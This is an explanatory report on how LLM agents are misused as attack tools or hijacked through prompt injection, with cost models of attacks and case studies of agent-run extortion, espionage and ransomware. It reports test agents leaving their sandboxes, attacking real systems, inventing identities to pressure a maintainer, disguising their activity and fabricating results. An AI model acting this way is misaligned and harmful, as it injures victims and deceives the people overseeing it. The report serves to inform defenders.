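# Adversarial misuse of LLM agents in the real world and the incentives behind it

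## LLM agents and the two ways they are misused

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to write by training on huge amounts of text. An LLM agent is an LLM that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. Agents shop, book travel and write software. Criminals and state hacking groups also use them, and outsiders sometimes turn an agent against the person it works for. Adversarial misuse covers both cases, and in both someone intends the harm.

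Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. This lets the model keep working toward a goal instead of stopping after one answer, as a chatbot does. The scaffolding first passes the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a request, such as to open a web page. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, which the model checks against the goal before choosing its next step. The scaffolding also saves notes, past results and the user's preferences, because the model by itself keeps nothing between sessions. The loop can run without human involvement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an assessment of test runs in which the models alternated between reasoning and tool calls, with no human turns, for roughly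 10 to 34 hours of work per run.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announces a wider release of the company's personal agents, called Dots, gives an everyday example. A Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves, which is the only decision the user has to make. The Dot remembers the purchase, finds the new price and the policy in the browser, and compares them to see whether a claim is worth making.

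### How far agents have spread

Meta opened its own personal agent, Muse, to users in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people there had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive also told analysts that a quarter of adopters use Muse daily, that shopping is the most common use, and that the average purchase is over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). In the first week, Meta had to get the payment processor Stripe to raise credit limits.

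Account numbers can make a new product look more widely used than it is. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* draws on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. That is still a lot of people for such a new agent.

OpenAI launched Dots in the same month, at first for personal subscribers on a $100 plan. On 2 December it extended them to subscribers who pay $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*) and to Europe. OpenAI switches Dots on by default for companies on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan.

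The usefulness of such an agent depends on what its user connects to it. A Dot can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts its user links. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American users can approve a Dot's purchases through a service called ChatGPT Wallet, and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Muse makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to customers' bank accounts. Users also commonly connect Muse to their email and calendars, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same Meta call.

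Inside companies the arrangements are often less deliberate. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes business units deploying AI tools without IT review. It also describes staff coming across sensitive files they should never have been able to open, because language models make old permission mistakes easy to find. Agents will probably also take in more content from strangers. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let consumers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents. An agent using it would routinely act on messages that its owner neither wrote nor saw.

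### Instrument and target

An agent is an instrument of misuse when the person running it intends the harm. For example, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a financially motivated actor used a system of several agents to compromise thousands of credentials.

An agent is a target when an outsider turns it against the person or company it works for. Companies hire Mandiant to test their systems by attacking them, and in one test its staff got a client's agent to email them private data whenever a particular user logged in. Attackers often use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page.

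The television refund could involve either kind of misuse. A customer who never bought a television could use an agent to file false refund claims. A dishonest website could also target a visiting agent with text meant to make it act against the buyer.

Who can help stop an attack depends on whether the agent is the attacker's instrument or target. When the agent is an instrument, its operator is the adversary, so it falls to the model's developer and the intended victims to resist. The developer can refuse requests or close the account. When the agent is a target, its operator is the victim and wants the attack to fail, so closing the operator's account would only add to the damage. A hijacked agent also already has access to the victim's accounts, which an attacker using an agent as an instrument must find a way to get.

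Researchers from Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org made a similar distinction before agents were common. The Decoder's *AI-powered opinion manipulation emerges as the biggest threat of generative models* summarises their analysis of 200 media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. Most of the cases exploited what AI systems could do, and a minority attacked the systems themselves. The most common abuse was manipulating the likeness or identity of real people. At that time, an attacker who subverted a chatbot mostly got it to write something it shouldn't, whereas a subverted agent can also take actions such as sending emails or making payments.

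### Harm that nobody asked for

Some of the best-documented harm by agents in 2026 fits neither description, because no person intended it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, warned that a breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. ITPro recounts days of speculation about an "external AI agent" before OpenAI said that its own models had caused the breach. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation, without some of the usual restrictions.

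Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Anthropic at first attributed these events mainly to operational failure, with models mistaking real targets for simulated ones. After a longer analysis, it decided this explanation was too generous. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic found no sign of goals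 beyond the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into the same problem in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. However, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means. The rates therefore can't show how often agents would take such actions in ordinary use.

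Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counted the AISI case as at least the fourth such disclosure within a month. More followed in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that these involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

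None of these incidents is adversarial misuse, which requires a person who means harm, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. The public did not know for days whose agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an investigator who finds an agent's traces may be unable to infer its operator's intent from them. One of the AISI agents also planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to pick up, so those assistants were targeted without a human attacker. The incidents are still directly relevant to misuse because a model that does such things unasked, with its filters off, can presumably do them for someone who asks.

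### The actors and the evidence about them

Criminals misuse agents to make money through theft, extortion or fraud. State services want secrets, influence over foreign audiences and sometimes money. Mandiant lists a North Korean group that used Google's Gemini model to research cryptocurrency in support of state-backed theft. Activists want to disrupt or embarrass an opponent and draw attention to a cause. Hired firms want the fees that clients pay for break-ins, surveillance or propaganda. Opportunistic customers want a refund, discount or free service they are not owed, and many probably don't think of themselves as attackers. Google's and Mandiant's reports deal almost entirely with states and criminals, so the motives of the other groups are less well documented.

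Much of the public record consists of threat reports, in which a company describes misuse that it detected and stopped. The May 2026 issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series from Google's threat intelligence group, drew on Mandiant's work for hacked clients, activity in Gemini and the group's own research. Each company chooses what to include, so these reports are a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is.

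Incident investigations reconstruct one or a few events from logs and transcripts. Even thorough investigations can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth only while gathering material for an outside reviewer, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Researchers also measure the web itself, for example by counting public pages that contain instructions planted for agents. Controlled tests, such as AISI's exercises and the attacks that Mandiant's clients commission, show what an agent can do, or what an attacker can make it do, whether or not anyone has tried it on a real victim.

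### From advice to action

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes how government-backed hacking groups and propaganda operations used Gemini at a time when attackers still used AI mainly as an adviser. The hacking groups came from more than 20 countries, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. They asked for help with researching targets, fixing code and translating. The propaganda operations used Gemini to invent personas and tailor messages, and Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of that use.

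The government-backed groups mostly gained speed from using AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not seen any of them use it to discover new software vulnerabilities or devise new kinds of attack, and that attempts to use Gemini against Google's own products had failed. According to the report, generative AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume". In this pattern of use, a person read the answer, decided what to do with it and carried out the attack.

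During 2025, some attackers began connecting models to their own software. In June, according to Mandiant, Google identified experimental malware that used Gemini to rewrite its own code every hour. Google also found that APT28, a Russian state group, was using malware against Ukraine that queried a language model for commands to steal documents. This was the first time anyone had observed malware doing this in a live operation. By November, Google (2025) was describing a "new operational phase of AI abuse".

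This kind of malware is only partly agentic. APT28's tool got one-line commands from the model, which, by Mandiant's description, did not plan the theft or judge how it was going. Mandiant is a little inconsistent about when real agents arrived. In the introduction to its March 2026 report, it describes attackers moving to "full operationalization" of AI in 2025, with agents that navigate systems under minimal human oversight. In the same report's timeline, it describes only "emerging interest in agentic AI capabilities" in the last quarter of 2025, though it also mentions AI-orchestrated espionage by November.

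The 2026 reports are less ambiguous. In September, Google warned that hackers were using agents to automate stages of an attack and to harvest credentials with less human direction (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*). On 16 November, the company published a summary of its newest findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026). The summary also promotes a product Google sells to protect against such attacks, so its title warrants some skepticism. AISI's exercise also provides evidence of the capability, independent of Google. Without a human operator directing any of these steps, the agent researched a project's maintainers, made up people to lobby one of them, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public.

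## What an attacker pays and gains

Five quantities decide whether an attack for money is worth attempting. An attempt succeeds with probability p and then brings in a gain V. It costs c whether or not it succeeds. The authorities catch the attacker with probability q and impose a penalty S, measured in money so that it can go into the same sum. On average, then,

expected profit = pV − c − qS

An attempt pays if this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for V gives the break-even value, which is the smallest gain from a successful attack at which attempting it pays:

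break-even value = (c + qS) / p

Dividing the cost of an attempt by p, the probability that it succeeds, gives the average cost per success, with failed attempts included. If one attempt in a thousand works, the attacker has to earn enough from that success to cover the cost of all thousand.

### An invented example

Suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds, that a success brings $2,000, and that attackers face no penalty. Each attempt then brings in $2 on average. If a person puts $20 of labour into each attempt, the attacker loses $18 per attempt and would break even only if a success brought $20,000. If an agent does the same work for $0.50, with the same success rate and the same victims, the attacker makes $1.50 per attempt and would break even at $500 per success.

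| Invented case | p | c | Average takings (pV) | Expected profit | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 0.1% | $20 | $2 | −$18 | $20,000 |
| Agent | 0.1% | $0.50 | $2 | $1.50 | $500 |
| Agent facing better defences | 0.05% | $1 | $1 | $0 | $2,000 |

The last row shows how a defence can work without stopping every attack. If an extra confirmation step halves the chance of success and account checks double the cost of an attempt, the profit is back to zero. Defenders can also reduce V, for example by limiting how much an account can pay out in a day. AI developers' safeguards also lower p and raise c, since refusals make attempts fail and closed accounts take time to replace.

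At these odds, an attacker averages about one success per 1,000 attempts, which cost $500 with the agent. But the chance of no success after 1,000 attempts is still 37%, and it takes 5,000 to bring it below 1%. Someone paying $20 an attempt would have to risk $100,000 to make that many, while the agent's operator would risk only $2,500.

Penalties also matter more when attempts are cheap, because the expected penalty can then easily be an attacker's largest expense. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a punishment the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid, so qS is $1. This raises the break-even value for human labour by 5%, from $20,000 to $21,000, but triples it for the agent, from $500 to $1,500.

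### Crime as a choice

The formula simplifies one by the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. On this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker therefore thought that a useful theory of crime does not need to include inherited traits or psychological inadequacies.

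Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the chance of conviction (q above), f is the punishment (S above), Y is the income from the offence, and U measures how much the offender values each outcome. If the offender cares only about the average amount of money, this simplifies to income minus expected punishment, or Y − qS in the notation above. Replacing Y with average takings less costs, pV − c, gives the formula at the start of this section.

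The simplified formula, pV − c − qS, leaves out the offender's attitude to risk, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of getting caught. According to Becker, people with judicial experience commonly believed that the chance of getting caught matters more, but he could find no prominent theory that explained why. If they were right, tracing the people behind agents would deter more misuse than longer sentences would.

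Better legal earnings normally discourage crime, because fraud takes time that could be spent earning wages. An agent that works in the background takes little of its operator's time, so this deterrent is probably weaker. Someone with a decent job can have an agent try a false refund claim without giving up paid work.

### Mass-produced and targeted attacks

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used similar reasoning to explain why most careless people escape harm online. When he wrote *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), close to two billion people used the internet, and only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. The paper separates scalable attacks, such as spam, from targeted ones, which need some effort for each person. For scalable attacks, the cost C of reaching N people hardly grows with N. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*,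 Herley (2016) writes that C(2N) is much smaller than 2·C(N). For targeted attacks, reaching twice as many people costs twice as much.

According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley said in a talk on the 2010 paper that with a scalable attack "you attack everyone as often as possible". A targeted attacker can't afford this and has to pick people whose value is far above average and visible from outside. Wealth and fame are concentrated enough for such people to exist, but most people aren't among them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, gives the example that knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

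At a hypothetical price of $0.50 per person, an agent could find the names of a million people's dogs for $500,000. That is still expensive, but the same research at $20 per person would cost $20 million. By making it cheaper to research each person, agents make less valuable targets worth attacking. Targeted attacks still aren't scalable in Herley's sense, because each additional victim adds to the cost.

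*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the same change in terms of breadth and depth. Previously, attackers could hit millions of people with a generic attack or put a lot of work into one valuable target, but almost never both. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, is generic because nearly everyone wants their files back. A language model could instead search each victim's messages and photographs for what that person would pay most to keep private.

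Obscure software used to have a similar protection. Finding a flaw in a program and learning to exploit it has a large fixed cost, which attackers recover by using the flaw against many people. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10,000,000, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Attackers therefore mostly left small programs alone, and honest security researchers had little reason to examine them either. If agents reduce the fixed cost enough, those programs become worth attacking, and they are likely to contain flaws that nobody has looked for.

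Language models' mistakes harm attackers less than they would harm most businesses. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

Attackers used to lose more when they chose the wrong targets. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats targets who yield nothing as the attacker's false positives. The 2016 paper calculates how accurately an attacker must select targets. If one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without.

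Cheap attempts relax this requirement a great deal. To recover its costs from gains of $2,000, an attack at $20 an attempt must succeed once in 100 attempts, and an attack at $0.50 once in 4,000. If one person in 10,000 is viable, the signs must be 100 times as common among viable targets at the higher price and only 2.5 times at the lower one. Selection as good as a mammogram would be nowhere near enough for the expensive attack and ample for the cheap one. (This leaves out the cost of gathering the signs. Herley assumes it is small next to the cost of an attack, which is harder to believe when the attack costs fifty cents.)

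### What attempts have cost in tests

The best cost measurements come from smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules. A flaw in one can let a thief take the money directly, so researchers can price an attack by running it on a simulated copy of the blockchain. All the smart-contract tests described here ran in simulation.

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) gave agents 36 contracts that real attackers had exploited between April 2021 and April 2025. They ran six models twice on each contract. Each attempt cost between $0.01 and $3.59, for a total of $335. The models produced working attacks on 26 contracts, worth $9.33 million, but $8.59 million of this came from a single contract. OpenAI's o3-pro, the most expensive model, succeeded in 54% of its runs, while the cheapest models succeeded in 15% to 18%.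 Only o3-pro and OpenAI's o3 exploited the $8.59 million contract, so an attacker using only the cheapest models would have missed most of the money.

A real attacker doesn't know in advance which contracts have flaws, so Gervais and Zhou also calculated the return from scanning new contracts at $3 each, assuming that one in 1,000 is exploitable and that a rival gets to half of those first. Each scan then has a 0.05% chance of success, so a successful exploit must yield $6,000 ($3 / 0.0005) for the attacker to break even. The $3 figure is a little low, since o3-pro's average cost was $3.59, which would raise the break-even value to about $7,200.

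Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the success rate on unknown flaws instead of assuming it, in a study Anthropic published in December 2025. They selected 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws and at least $1,000 in associated tradable funds. OpenAI's GPT-5 checked all of them for $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two new flaws. At that success rate of 0.07%, a flaw had to be worth $1,738 to break even. The two flaws were worth $1,847 on average, so the profit was $109 per flaw.

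That margin is very thin, and the exercise would have lost money if the agent had missed either of the two contracts. The gain also depended on timing. One flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it, but would have yielded nearly $19,000 at its peak a few months earlier. A real thief exploited the other flaw four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000.

Xiao and colleagues found that the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models, released within about six months. An attacker could therefore get roughly 3.4 times as many successes for the same money. The team also reports that simulated takings from contracts hacked after the models' training data ended doubled every 1.3 months, but that trend deserves less weight because two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

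*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a successor using newer models, tested agents on 200 past incidents. The most successful agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation at $2.39 per case. The cost per attempt was no lower than in 2025, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Every contract in the test had already been hacked, so the result shows the cost of an attempt but not the break-even value for a search among contracts not known to be vulnerable.

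Attacking ordinary software looked less profitable in early 2025. Carlini and colleagues spent $270 having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54, and human inspection confirmed flaws in 19 of those, three of them severe. They judged such attacks uneconomic because each severe flaw cost $90 to find, plus the time of the people checking. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 for reports of the same type of flaw.

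The same paper includes a break-even calculation from its tests with 2024 models, which are now outdated. Searching half a million old company emails for passwords cost $1.50 with a conventional tool and roughly $60 to $100 with a language model. The model found about twice as many passwords, so it was worth the extra money if a password would bring the attacker more than $0.40.

All these figures cover little more than the cost of running the model. They leave out most of the human checking, the equipment, the laundering of proceeds and the risk of arrest, so the full cost of a real attack is higher. But attackers may not pay for the model at all if they use a stolen API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid service, with the charges going to the key's owner.

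### What agents leave expensive

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that autonomy reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs while "leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged". Targets that were barely worth attacking then become profitable, and attackers make more attempts with less attention to each. This is an interpretation of cases that Anthropic chose as notable, and the paper doesn't report what the attackers spent or earned. The claim about skill and labour agrees well with the experiments.

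Anthropic's claim about payoffs is more debatable, because a better agent can take a larger share of what a victim has. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held and had no meaningful correlation with the attack's complexity, which supports Anthropic. But in simulated attacks on one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus attacked many more of the places where the same flaw appeared. Tailored blackmail would likewise get more money out of the same victim.

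Turning access into money remains difficult. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves rely on money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Thieves can use each mule only once or twice. Herley concluded that the supply of mules limited the business far more than the supply of passwords did, and noted that stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Criminals who controlled about a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned only $2.7 million from it.

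An agent can do the clerical part of a theft cheaply. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a model used a bank's website to order a $500 transfer, at a cost of about $3. The account was part of the experiment, and the bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient. Thieves who steal cryptocurrency avoid much of this trouble, so other kinds of attack may not pay as readily as the smart-contract tests suggest.

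In the cases that Anthropic describes, human operators also still chose the targets, decided how to make money from them and reviewed the results, even when agents ran the steps between. Anyone can see on a blockchain how much a contract holds, but it is much harder to find out whether a company will pay to keep its data private, and a wrong guess can waste an entire intrusion. One criminal group took about 26 gigabytes of data from a victim and asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, though the demand does not show how much the group received, if anything.

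Agents don't reliably protect their operators from arrest either. A French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report searched 1.8 million mobile apps for credentials and still exposed the address of a server used in the operation. More attempts leave more traces, and an attacker who rents a commercial model gives its developer a record of the work. Stolen accounts reduce this risk by making the activity look like the owner's.

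### Gains other than money

Spies and activists often want things that have no market price. Becker allowed for such motives by counting an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic". V can then include the value of a stolen secret or publicity, as long as the attacker has some idea of what it is worth. When propagandists are hired, their client may value influence, while they earn a fee even if nobody believes them.

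An attacker who wants a file for its contents is finished once the file is out, as Herley observes, and doesn't have to turn it into money. A state employee working from home territory with the government's approval probably also has little fear of arrest. Ordinary criminals still have to turn what they steal into money and risk arrest, even when they use agents.

Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis because they reasoned that sophisticated state attackers already had all the resources they could need and would gain little from the models of the time. The 2026 cases make this harder to defend. In one that Anthropic describes, the operators of a Russian espionage campaign targeted more than 20 organisations and automated much of their phishing and malware development. Even a well-funded service evidently has more targets than its staff can handle, so automation lets it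 pursue more of them.

A break-even value in dollars can mislead, most clearly when the attacker is an activist. In spring 2026, one French-speaking person used agents against European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and then published a searchable list of people linked to a political movement. An activist may attack a small think tank that reasonably feels safe because an extortionist would gain little from it. An activist who cares about that particular organisation also has no reason to switch to one with weaker security.

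### Whether defenders save as much

Gervais and Zhou calculated that the fall in costs helps attackers more than defenders, even though both can run the same agents at the same prices. In their model, an attacker and a defender race to scan each new contract, and each wins half the time. A winning attacker takes all of V, while a winning defender, an outside researcher, receives a bug bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw) of 10% of V. The defender therefore needs flaws worth $60,000 to break even, and the attacker needs flaws worth only $6,000. Each success widens the gap, because a $100,000 flaw would pay for about 33,000 more scans by the attacker but only 3,300 by the researcher.

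This tenfold gap comes entirely from the size of the bounty. Under the same assumptions, an owner who would lose all of V has the same break-even value as the attacker, $6,000. An owner who scans the contract before launching it has no rival to race, so the break-even value falls to $3,000. The argument that defenders benefit equally is therefore much stronger for owners who check their own code than for projects that wait for outsiders to do it. Attackers may also collect bounties themselves. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have received bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies they were extorting.

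Starting early also matters. Gervais and Zhou estimated that o3-pro would have a 46.5% chance of producing a working attack before the real attackers struck if it started as soon as a flaw appeared, 27% if it started a day later, and 21% if it started a week later. Defenders therefore have to scan continuously to get the full benefit, and someone has to act on the findings.

Often nobody fixes a flaw after researchers find it. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one vulnerable contract and found no way to contact the developer of another. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money from the first contract, but a thief took the money from the second. When Carlini and colleagues reported flaws in browser extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Cheap attacks newly put small, neglected projects at risk, and the owners of these projects are the least likely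 to run agents of their own.

Agents may also find repair harder than attack. Huang and colleagues recorded best scores of 43.7% for exploiting contracts and 23.4% for patching them. The scores come from different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because a good patch must block the attack and leave everything else working, while an attack only has to work once.

Agents can also overcome malware detection, which used to slow attackers down because they had to rebuild detected malware by hand. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". A bank's second confirmation is probably a more durable defence, because rewriting the malware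 doesn't help an attacker get past it.

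## Agents used to break into computer systems

An intruder breaking into an organisation usually looks for an exposed system, gets into it, uses it to reach other systems, and copies the valuable data. The intruder then sells the data, demands money for it or uses it in some other way. Skilled people used to do most of this themselves, with ordinary software to speed up the searching. Since the summer of 2025, investigators have documented a series of intrusions in which agents did much of the work.

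### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

One of the earliest cases involved a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

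The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones, helped with the break-ins as they happened, and sorted the stolen records. It chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to decide how much ransom to demand. The ransom notes it wrote quoted each victim's figures and threatened trouble with its industry's regulators. Most demands were for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of two to three days.

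The criminal had written standing instructions on preferred methods and how to rank targets. Anthropic regards these as a loose guide and says the agent made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Three months later, however, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this operation. Both descriptions can be true if the criminal supervised closely and usually accepted what the agent proposed, but outsiders can't tell how much of the judgement was the agent's. Anthropic banned the accounts. It doesn't report that any victim paid.

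### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and GTG-10002 in its 2026 report. The first targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

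The operators built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude, which they deceived about the purpose of the work. After a person entered a target, the agents mapped its systems and looked for weaknesses. A person then approved the break-in, approved the use of stolen passwords to go further, and made the final decision about which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

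Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The two timed sequences suggest a smaller human share, around 3% to 5% of the hours worked. The overall estimate presumably also includes planning and setup, which the sequences leave out.

The agents often overstated what they had found and sometimes made data up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Once inside a network, the group apparently passed the access to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them and notified the organisations affected.

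Independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no indicators of compromise, according to Check Point Research. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other defenders can look for in their own records. Without them, no outside company could confirm the campaign, connect it to a known Chinese group or test the estimate of 80% to 90%. Readers have to rely on the word of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people believing that its models are capable.

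The criticism weakens the report's details more than its central claim. The report is more credible because Anthropic admitted that its model invented results, which makes the product look worse. In 2026, investigators at other companies found agents doing the same kinds of work. This makes the 2025 campaign more plausible, though it can't confirm who ran it or how independently the agents acted. Anthropic's 2026 report does give technical traces for several operations, so outsiders can check at least part of it.

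### Fourteen companies and a careless intruder

Much better evidence about the division of labour came to light in June 2026, after an intruder copied his agents onto someone else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the intruder's entire working folder and gave it to OALABS Research, which described it in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Each session included the intruder's instructions, the tools the agent used and the model's written reasoning.

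The logs showed break-ins at 14 or more companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the man often typed little more than "recon this" and left the rest to Claude. The agent then researched the target's exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected data. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that his instructions were full of typing and grammatical errors.

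After each success, Claude wrote a report on how it had got in and estimated in dollars what the data might bring. The models resisted most when the man tried to turn stolen data into money. Across all the sessions, Claude flagged only nine violations of its usage rules and Codex only one, and most came at this stage. He eventually got a list of options that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. BGR reports that he also tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

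He also protected himself poorly. He had asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The agent supplied nearly all the technical skill for 14 break-ins, but it did not stop him from revealing these details. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

Logs like these overrepresent careless people, because careful attackers don't leave them exposed. Cisco's Talos group studied a larger collection with the same problem, made up of prompts and coding sessions that hackers accidentally exposed online. Even so, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers had all levels of skill. Most relied on closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's service.

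### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware operation that a language model had carried out from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) uses that name for the operator, whom nobody has publicly identified. The agent got in through an internet-facing server that ran software for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and keys, then attacked the real target, a separate server holding the victim's live databases. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

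Sysdig inferred from more than 600 pieces of code sent by the attacker that a model was in control. Comments in the code explained the purpose of each step and why some databases were worth more than others. People rarely write such comments in code they will use only once. When a login failed, the attacker sent a correct 15-line fix 31 seconds later. The attacker also acted on text planted in the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

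This is strong evidence that nobody was typing commands between the steps. It is much less clear how the operation began. Clark had no access to the agent's instructions and could not establish where the agent got the administrator password for the database server. The operator may have supplied it along with the target.

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not get the records back even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, but it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator controlled the wallet. The agent wrote in its comments that it had backed up the data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence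 of a backup.

Five days later, the security company Expel published a reply, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). In it, Expel's analyst Aaron Walton objects that second-hand reports had applied the name JadePuffer to the agent and left out the operator. Walton argues that a person directed the model and behaved like an amateur by not ensuring that anyone kept the decryption keys and not providing their own Bitcoin address. Walton also worries that talk of fully automated attacks will spread fear of AI systems that choose their own victims and shift blame away from people who can be held accountable.

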